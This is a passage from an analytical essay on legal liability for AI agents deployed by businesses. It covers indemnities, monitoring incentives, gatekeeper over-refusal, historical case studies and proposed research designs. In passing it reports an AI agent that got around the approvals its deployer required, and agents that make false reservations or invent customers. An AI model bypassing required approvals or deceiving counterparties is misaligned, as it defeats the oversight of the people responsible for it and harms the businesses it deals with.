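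A company may also run out of money without planning to. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of the organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 couldn't afford to compensate for the harm. Ramakrishnan points out that an AI developer facing a claim it can't pay might take bigger risks before the case reaches judgment. The developer can pay the claim and stay in business if the gamble succeeds, and would have gone bankrupt anyway if it fails.

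Compulsory insurance is the obvious remedy, within the limits described earlier. Courts could also let packers collect from the parent company whenever it sets up a subsidiary with too little money for the risk. Kraakman adds the possibility of suing managers personally. Rich companies normally insure or reimburse their managers, so personal liability matters most when the company can't pay. The people who set up the $100,000 subsidiary would then risk their own money, but the threat of being sued may also scare honest managers away from small AI companies.

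### Passing the loss to customers

A vendor can change its contracts instead of its company or its assets. An indemnity is a promise by the customer to reimburse the vendor for claims. A disclaimer or cap limits what the customer can claim from the vendor. These terms don't bind the packer, who never signed anything, but they affect who has a reason to prevent the loss.

Suppose the packer can sue the vendor directly, and the vendor could halve the 1% risk with a test that costs $3,000 a month for each customer. The test prevents an average of $10,000 of harm, so a vendor that expects to pay for the harm will run it. If a distributor with $5 million has promised to reimburse the vendor, the test saves the vendor nothing. The distributor should be willing to pay for the test, but it has to know the test exists, and most software buyers don't know about such tests.

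If the distributor has only $300,000, the vendor would still lose $1.7 million after each incident. The test saves the vendor $8,500 a month, so it runs the test despite the indemnity. The clause may bankrupt the distributor, but it only slightly weakens the vendor's incentive to test.

A cap does much more damage if the law lets the packer sue only the distributor. With the $60,000 cap in the vendor's licence, the test saves the vendor $300 a month, so the vendor won't run it. The distributor can't run the test or pay for the loss, so the packer bears most of it. A consumer like Alice, whose assistant's terms made her responsible for whatever it did, is even worse off because she also can't negotiate.

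Contracts between businesses are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how common such indemnities are for AI agents. Banning all indemnities, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would for developers, would go too far. If the distributor tells the AI agent to get the lowest price by any means, the vendor should be able to make the distributor pay for the result. Courts could enforce clauses that cover a customer's own instructions and refuse to enforce those that cover faults the customer had no practical way to find. Under this rule, vendors would raise their prices, and courts would have to decide which kind of fault caused the loss. Large customers that understand the risk would also lose the option of accepting it in return for a discount.

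### Making it worthwhile to look

Arlen and Kraakman compared several ways to stop liability from discouraging monitoring. They wrote about crimes by employees, but their reasoning also applies to a distributor deciding whether to keep detailed logs. The table uses the same figures as before and assumes that the distributor can pay any penalty. The packer's compensation would stay at $2 million, and the state would keep anything above that.

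| Rule | Average monthly cost without detailed logs | With detailed logs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for $2 million | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Strict liability for $2 million, but nobody can use the logs against the distributor | $4,000 | $3,400 |
| A penalty that falls as the chance of proof rises | $20,000 | $13,000 |
| A basic penalty, and a higher one for failing to monitor and report | $20,000 | $13,000 |

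Protecting the logs works because the distributor benefits from fewer false reservations without helping packers prove the rest. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had adopted a rule of this kind for environmental audits, usually on condition that the company promptly reported and fixed whatever it found. But many of these laws barred use of the audit in every kind of case, so prosecutors couldn't use it against the guilty employees either. Arlen and Kraakman preferred, at least in theory, to protect only the company. They doubted that this would work in practice, because officials who learn of a wrong from a company can hardly pretend not to know about it.

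For AI agents, this protection suits tests better than logs. A vendor that discovers before release that its agent tends to invent customers, tells its own customers and fixes the problem has probably prevented more harm than a lawsuit would. But the log of what the agent did on the packer's website may be the packer's only proof. An incident report falls in between. The law could keep the report out of court and still let the packer prove the same facts another way, although a company that expects this will be less willing to write one. If the law protects only the distributor, the packer could use the log against the vendor or the developer. Any such protection also gives companies a reason to label all their records as tests.

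The court avoids the loss of evidence by adjusting the penalty. It divides the harm by the chance that the packer could prove its case with the records the distributor actually kept. When caught, a distributor with poor records pays $10 million and one with good records pays $4 million. Better logs raise the chance of having to pay but lower the penalty in proportion, so the distributor's expected payment stays the same.

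That chance is hard to estimate. Once a packer has proved a case, a judge will tend to think that proof was always likely. Arlen and Kraakman knew of no legal system that used this rule. With software, a regulator could stage false reservations on copies of packers' websites and count how many an investigator traces, which would be expensive but better than guessing.

The adjusted penalty also gives the distributor little reason to report a fault. Suppose its log shows that the AI agent made a false reservation last week, and there is a 40% chance that the packer will find out on its own. Reporting costs the distributor $4 million for certain. If it says nothing, it faces a 40% chance of a $5 million penalty, or $2 million on average. If it stays silent, the packer still doesn't know who ruined its strawberries, even though the log revealed the fault.

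Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour what they call composite liability in many cases. The company always pays a basic penalty for the harm, which gives it a reason to prevent wrongs and to avoid activities that aren't worth their risk. It pays a much higher penalty if it also failed to monitor, investigate or report. In this example, the basic penalty would be $4 million. Keeping quiet would cost the company 40% of the higher penalty on average, so reporting would be cheaper if the higher penalty were more than $10 million.

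The distributor's duties might be to keep detailed logs, have somebody read the alerts, repeat its tests after every update, and tell the packer within a few days of finding a false reservation. Precautions are also at issue in the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, which, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, alleges that the company developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

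The scheme's main drawback is that courts would have to decide whether the monitoring was good enough. They could ask whether a particular check that the distributor skipped, such as an alert for any order above 60 tonnes, would have prevented more harm than it cost, without working out the ideal amount of monitoring. Daniel Fischel and Alan Sykes, whose objection Kraakman reports, expected courts to make mistakes and impose more liability than the harm justified. Lowering the basic penalty can make up for some of this, but a distributor that fears such mistakes might still pay for pointless monitoring.

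If a distributor loses its whole penalty reduction for failing one duty, it may give up on the others, so Arlen and Kraakman suggested separate reductions for monitoring and reporting. They also warned against giving the full reduction only to companies that report a wrong before the government finds it, because companies might then spend too much on monitoring in order to find it first. They approved of the general approach of the American sentencing guidelines for companies, in force since 1991, but thought the guidelines had roughly this flaw.

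Ramakrishnan considers similar additions for AI developers. A developer that harms someone could owe extra damages if it hadn't tried to discover and disclose the incident, or hadn't hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired such investigators. Independent investigators may be hard to find, however, because former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that test those companies' models, and these organisations rely on the companies for access.

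All of these penalties also depend on the company being able to pay. A distributor with $5 million could lose no more than that under the composite rule, so skipping the logs would cost it $10,000 a month, while keeping them would cost $13,000. Arlen and Kraakman propose inspecting such companies before anything goes wrong and penalising poor monitoring directly. Skipping the logs would save this distributor $36,000 a year, so a $40,000 fine at a yearly inspection would be enough to make it keep them.

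The largest AI developers are in the same position when the possible harm exceeds everything they own. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but has since concluded that liability can't be the main safeguard. Developers should have a legal duty to investigate the dangers of their models, and officials or independent experts should have the power to check their work before anyone gets hurt. That power would let them see a developer's test results without having to stay on good terms with it.

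## Whether liability makes organisations deploy more carefully

The distributor could respond to liability by checking its AI agent more carefully, by making its losses harder to trace or collect, or by giving up AI agents. Nobody has measured how often deployers respond in each of these ways. The best evidence on whether liability makes organisations more careful comes from older cases, in which the law changed how much factories, banks, employers, landlords or suppliers stood to lose.

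### Parent companies and polluted ground

Parent companies usually don't have to pay their subsidiaries' debts, but American law on toxic waste used to make an exception in much of the country. Under the 1980 Superfund statute, the government can make whoever owns or operates a polluted site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, which many subsidiaries can't afford. Federal appeals courts in seven of eleven regions made the parent pay as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, if it had the power to. Courts in the other four made the parent pay only if it had abused the company form, for example to commit fraud.

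In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court rejected the broader tests for holding a parent company liable. A parent that hadn't abused the company form would now have to pay only if it had run the polluting plant itself. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the seven regions where the ruling reduced parents' liability with plants in the four where it changed little. They used emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003, and could compare plants that had the same parent but were in different regions.

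In the five years after the ruling, the affected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground, relative to the others. They also became 15–17% less likely to modify equipment or production processes to reduce waste. Production and employment hardly changed, so the plants took less care at about the same level of activity.

Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes a regional trend an unlikely explanation. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, where the parent's liability mattered most. Investors seem to have valued the change. Parents with many plants in the affected regions gained about 1% in value relative to other parents in the days after the Supreme Court heard the arguments, though not after the ruling itself.

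The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution. Akey and Appel dealt with the zeros by adding one pound to every figure and taking logarithms, so the 5–9% doesn't translate directly into extra pounds of waste. But they found a similar increase among plants that were already polluting the ground in 1997. The comparison also depends on only eleven regions, although leaving out any one didn't change the conclusion.

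This is good evidence for making a parent pay when its subsidiary can't, as with the distributor's $100,000 purchasing subsidiary. It is also relevant to the worry that liability based on control discourages companies from supervising. Four of the seven regions had made parents pay only if they actually controlled the subsidiary, which gave parents a reason to stay out of its operations. But when the rule ended, pollution rose about as much in those regions as in the other three, so the rule had apparently made parents more careful on balance.

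### Bankers who married at the right time

Managers may respond differently when their own property is at risk. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after such a law passed had less to lose if their bank failed than those who married before.

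Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, made more loans that were risky or fraudulent, and took longer to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878, so not all of their risky lending paid off.

The wedding dates were not randomly assigned. Bankers who married later were presumably younger on average, and young bankers may take more risks regardless of liability. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which youth alone wouldn't easily explain.

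These results give some support to proposals to make an AI company's directors personally liable. But a manager of a small nineteenth-century bank could look at a loan and ask who the borrower was, while a director whose company runs thousands of AI agents can't review each of their decisions.

### Why gatekeepers refuse too many people

Parent companies and bankers profited from the activity they were supposed to control, so they had a reason to continue it safely. Other sponsors gain very little from the people they let in. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) discusses liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He also gives the example of a proposal, then before Congress, to penalise employers who hired unauthorised immigrants.

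A gatekeeper's refusal ends its own risk, but most of the cost falls on the person it turns away. Let g be what the gatekeeper gains by admitting someone, q the chance that this person misbehaves, and L what the gatekeeper then loses. It will admit the person only if

g > q · L

For everyone taken together, admission is worthwhile if

g + b > q · h

where b is the benefit to the newcomer and everyone else, and h is the harm. Even if the law sets L exactly equal to h, the gatekeeper still ignores b.

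Suppose the operator of a website where packers sell fruit is liable for losses that buyers cause. It earns $200 a month in fees from each buyer, and each buyer's account is worth another $1,500 a month to the buyer and the packers. A distributor wants to join as a buyer and use an unfamiliar AI agent that has a 0.1% chance each month of causing a $500,000 loss, or $500 on average. The operator refuses because it would lose an average of $300 a month, even though accepting would have left everyone together $1,200 a month better off on average.

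The website could solve this by charging the distributor $300 more, which the distributor might gladly pay. Employers and landlords often can't do the same, because charging foreign applicants more would be discrimination. They may also gain almost nothing by accepting a particular applicant, since another is usually waiting. In that case, even a tiny risk is enough reason to refuse.

Better information helps too. If a test costing $50 a month prevented four-fifths of the losses, the website's total cost would fall to $150, and it would admit the AI agent. *Foundations for Platform Liability (2025)* argues that economics no longer justifies a broad legal shield for online platforms, partly because they can now use AI to monitor their users. Many of the users who cause harm can't pay for it, and many of the victims don't use the platform. But cheap monitoring reduces wrongful refusals only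 if it is accurate. Software that mistakes honest buyers for dishonest ones would let the website refuse more honest buyers at lower cost.

### Employers who became answerable for workers' papers

Later in 1986, Congress adopted the policy in Kraakman's example. Employers had to check the papers of everyone they hired, and faced civil and criminal penalties if they knowingly hired someone without permission to work. Congress worried that employers would avoid hiring anyone who looked or sounded foreign, so it banned such discrimination and told its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out whether employers were discriminating.

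GAO's *Immigration Reform* (1990) reports a survey of more than 9,400 employers, chosen to represent 4.6 million. An estimated 10% said the law had led them to start discriminating by national origin. Some of these employers had begun to reject applicants whose accent or appearance made the employer suspicious, and others checked papers only for people who seemed foreign. Another 9% had started hiring only people born in the United States or refusing those with temporary work documents.

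GAO also sent pairs of applicants with similar qualifications to 360 employers in Chicago and San Diego. Each pair had one Hispanic applicant with a foreign accent and one Anglo applicant without one. The Anglo applicants received 52% more job offers.

This second test shows what employers did, but not that the law caused it, because GAO had no comparable test from before 1986 and no group of employers outside the law. The evidence on cause therefore comes from what employers said. They had a reason to hide illegal conduct, so the 10% may be too low. Some may also have blamed the government for prejudices they would have acted on anyway. GAO acknowledged that it had no comparison, but judged that the law had caused a substantial amount of the discrimination.

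The penalties that produced this response were fairly small. By September 1989 the immigration service had assessed about $17 million in fines for roughly 39,500 violations, mostly incomplete forms, or about $430 per violation. This fits the theory, because an employer with plenty of applicants loses little by rejecting one.

GAO put more emphasis on confusion. Workers could prove their status with any of 17 documents, forgeries were common, and 78% of employers wanted a simpler or better system. GAO thought discrimination would fall if all workers had to use a smaller set of documents that were harder to forge. The law also seemed to be reducing illegal immigration, so it had made employers more careful about unauthorised workers, but it had led some of them to refuse people who were entitled to work.

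### English landlords and the right to rent

England gave landlords a similar duty in 2016. Under the "right to rent" rules, a landlord must check that a tenant is allowed to live in the country. The Independent reported in 2017 that landlords who failed to check could be fined up to £3,000 per tenant, and that persistent offenders could go to prison for up to five years.

Suppose two people offer a landlord the same rent. One has a British passport, and the other has a residence document the landlord has never seen. If the landlord thinks accepting the unfamiliar document carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £3,000 fine, the expected cost is only £3. The landlord still chooses the passport holder, because that costs nothing. The rejected applicant may spend another month looking for a home.

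*Passport Please* (2017) found signs of this. The study was by JCWI, a charity that gives immigrants legal advice and campaigned on the rules. In its survey, 51% of landlords said the scheme made them less likely to consider tenants from outside the European Union, according to EIN, an immigration law website, and 42% were less likely to rent to anyone without a British passport. The Independent noted that only 108 landlords responded. Other organisations helped distribute the surveys, so the respondents may not have been typical.

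JCWI also analysed 1,708 enquiries from researchers posing as people looking for a home. Foreign tenants with permanent permission to stay were 20% more likely than British citizens to be turned down or ignored. White British tenants without a passport were 11% more likely to be turned down or ignored than those with one. For British tenants from ethnic minorities, the difference was 26%. These figures are more convincing than the survey because they record how landlords behaved. However, they cover only the first contact with a landlord, and landlords' preference for passports might partly predate the law.

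By contrast, the government's own evaluation, *Right to Rent scheme*, reports no statistically significant increase in race discrimination as a result of the rules. BVA BDRC, a research company, carried out the work with Kath Scanlon of the London School of Economics between September 2019 and October 2021, using mystery shoppers as well as surveys and interviews with landlords. Some landlords did discriminate, including against people who received state benefits, but the researchers couldn't clearly attribute this to the scheme.

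The two studies are more compatible than they seem. A landlord who asks everybody for a passport treats people without one worse, whatever their race. But JCWI's larger gap for minority tenants suggests that race mattered too. The later study didn't confirm this, though the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that there was none, particularly if only a minority of landlords changed their behaviour. The English evidence is therefore weaker than the American evidence. Both show that applicants had unequal chances more clearly than they show how much of the inequality came from liability.

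If the law made packers answer for the AI agents they let in, they could behave like these landlords. They could favour an agent from a large vendor with a familiar certificate, as the landlords favoured tenants with passports. An agent from a small vendor might be just as safe, but a packer with enough other buyers would gain nothing by checking. GAO's advice on documents suggests using one credential that is hard to forge and that every packer recognises.

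### Suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers

A company can also refuse to deal with a whole industry. In the 1980s, large firms such as DuPont and Dow supplied most of the polymers and silicone used in many medical implants. They told implant makers that testing the finished devices wasn't the suppliers' job. Then jaw implants made by Vitek began to fail, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers soon faced lawsuits over breast implants too.

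Suppliers became worried about selling to any implant maker, and some withdrew from the market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect on new inventions by comparing American patents for implants with those for other medical devices, counting patents that companies applied for between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that those devices' failures wouldn't distort the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices.

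Galasso and Luo found that implant patents by American firms fell even relative to those of foreign firms, which faced similar demand but could buy more easily from foreign suppliers. They made this comparison because patients might have lost confidence in implants generally, and implant makers might have feared being sued themselves. Data on regulatory approvals also showed a decline. Patents for the polymers themselves didn't fall, even at DuPont, because only a small share of the suppliers' materials went into implants.

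Congress exempted most suppliers from liability in 1998, provided they didn't help to design or make the implants. Implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. They didn't subtract the value of any injuries that the caution prevented, so the study shows that liability reduced invention, but not that the reduction was too large.

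Liability doesn't usually reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which higher liability went with more research or patents on average, perhaps because companies had more reason to invent safer products. Implants were different because a few large suppliers faced unpredictable claims from a market in which they earned little.

A newer study examines product launches, which are closer to the decision to deploy an AI agent. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, linked lawsuits against leading medical device companies to their new products. Companies that were sued launched fewer products afterwards, and so did other companies selling the same kind of device. They found no decline in launches of other kinds of device and no slowdown in patenting. But people sue over devices that have gone wrong, so some of these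 companies may have held back products because they had discovered a problem, which is what liability is supposed to achieve.

Galasso and Luo expect that the pattern they found in implants could also appear in AI and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many companies that build products are too small to pay damages. A model developer that sells to thousands of small vendors is in roughly DuPont's position. If it earns $500 a month from each purchasing agent and expects to pay $8,000 in damages, it will raise its price sharply or stop serving purchasing agents. It could still sell the same model for writing advertisements.

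But AI agents may become a large part of a developer's business, in which case the developer would lose more by withdrawing than DuPont did. A developer can also train its model not to deceive people, whereas a polymer supplier had little influence over how an implant maker designed a jaw joint. Giving AI developers an exemption like the one Congress gave suppliers in 1998 would therefore remove a much more useful incentive.

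### What deployers of AI agents have done so far

No published study seems to have compared organisations that face more liability for the AI agents they deploy with similar organisations that face less. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the controls and policies that companies can buy, or what companies say about themselves. It doesn't show whether they are careful because they expect to pay for harm.

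Counting the sponsors of AI agents in Microsoft Entra wouldn't show how cautious Microsoft's customers are, because Microsoft now requires every agent identity there to have one. Controls can also fail. The Singapore working group heard about an AI agent that got around the approvals its deployer required. Researchers would therefore have to check both whether a company has a control and whether it works.

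Insurance is slightly more informative because someone has to pay for it. Leung and colleagues counted 14 AI policies and additions, which suggests that insurers expect some demand but doesn't show how many deployers have bought one.

The figure closest to describing deployers comes from a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. This suggests that many companies deploy agents before their controls are ready. However, some of the other four-fifths may not use agents yet, and each business decided for itself what "mature" meant. Statements in company filings would also be hard to interpret, because a listed company can get into trouble for failing to warn investors of a risk. Its lawyers will therefore tend to list AI liability whether or not the company has changed its purchasing.

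| Possible response to liability | What researchers could measure | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting permissions | The share of AI agents that can open accounts or spend money on their own | The vendor's default settings |
| Requiring approvals | How many requests staff refuse, and how long they spend on each | Staff don't trust the AI agent to do the job well |
| Buying insurance | Policies bought, their limits and their deductibles | A customer or lender demanded it |
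| Delaying | Time between a successful trial and full use | Technical problems or a lack of money |
| Proceeding regardless | AI agents that run without any of these controls | The company doesn't know it could be liable |

### What could make deployers too careless or too cautious

Rivals with less to lose can undercut a careful deployer. A solvent distributor that is strictly liable pays $14,000 a month for checks and the remaining damages. This adds 8 cents a kilogram if it sells about 173 tonnes of strawberries a month. A rival with only $300,000 to lose skips the checks and expects to pay $3,000 a month in damages, or less than 2 cents a kilogram. It can charge 6 cents a kilogram less and earn the same profit, so the careful distributor may lose its customers before any AI agent causes harm.

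The pollution study suggests that companies short of money are also quicker to cut precautions. The increase in waste came mainly from plants whose parent companies were close to financial distress or already had environmental debts. If the same is true of AI companies, a start-up that has to impress investors within six months may give little thought to a lawsuit that could come in three years.

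But competition also limits excessive caution. A distributor that refuses a safe and profitable AI agent will lose business to one that accepts it, whereas a landlord with twenty applicants doesn't face that pressure. The individual who approves the AI agent may not feel it either. Suppose the agent earns the distributor $15,000 a month and costs it $14,000 a month including checks, a gain of $12,000 a year. If the head of purchasing would lose her job after a false reservation, at a cost to her of $100,000, the 0.2% monthly risk gives her an expected loss of about $2,400 a year. She gets no share of the $12,000, so she refuses. The distributor could pay her a bonus of more than $2,400 a year, or promise not to dismiss her if she has carried out the checks.

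Liability can also discourage AI agents that mainly benefit people who don't pay for them. Suppose a charity uses an AI agent to help poor families apply for benefits they are entitled to. The families gain $50,000 a month, while errors in the applications cause $4,000 of harm. The charity earns nothing from the service, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it may have to close the service, even though the service does far more good than harm. A negligence rule would let the charity continue as long as it took reasonable care, and a public fund could compensate the people harmed.

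The risk of causing a very large harm can make companies careless or drive them out of a market. Companies that couldn't pay for a disaster have little reason to prevent it. Akey and Appel mention government cleanup claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion against Asarco. Both companies went bankrupt, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it had claimed. The implant suppliers could pay, but some left the market because they couldn't predict how much they would owe. With AI, developers with little money could ignore the risk of a disaster, while rich ones could refuse to sell for uses where the benefits are large.

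### How researchers could find out

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude losses from generative AI. Liability policies usually last a year, so an insurer that adopted such a clause would have removed cover from some clients in February and from others in November, as their policies came up for renewal. Companies generally chose their renewal dates for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could therefore compare how carefully similar companies deployed AI during the months when only some of them had lost cover.

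The researchers would need the AI agents' old settings and logs from both groups to see whether companies limited permissions, added approvals or switched their agents off after losing cover. They would also have to ask what each company thought its policy covered, because a company that hadn't read the new clause had no reason to react. Some companies would have bought separate AI insurance, and the researchers should count that as a response.

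A trial could test the theory more directly. A website where packers sell fruit could recruit deployers for a year and then randomly assign them no liability for false reservations, liability of up to $500,000, or liability of up to $2 million. Assigning liability after they joined would separate its effect on their behaviour from its effect on who takes part, as the South African lender did with its referral bonuses. If checks cost $10,000 a month, the theory predicts that $500,000 would make little difference and that $2 million would make solvent deployers buy the checks. Few companies would accept the risk without payment, but the researchers could pay everyone the same fee in advance without affecting their incentive to be careful.

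If the checks cut the monthly chance of a false reservation from 1% to 0.2%, the researchers would need about 1,500 months of operation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means running 125 AI agents per group for a year. The agents should run on several different models, so that one faulty update couldn't determine the result. The researchers should also count useful orders that the AI agents no longer placed and new packers that deployers stopped considering. Otherwise, switching off a good AI agent would look like a success.

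Researchers could also try a form of mystery shopping, building a mock website for a fruit packer that offers free cancellation and recording which AI agents reserve more fruit than they need. This would find many more false reservations than waiting for them to occur at real packers, and it wouldn't waste any fruit. It wouldn't show how companies prepare for a disaster that might happen once in forty years, because a year-long trial would probably not include one.
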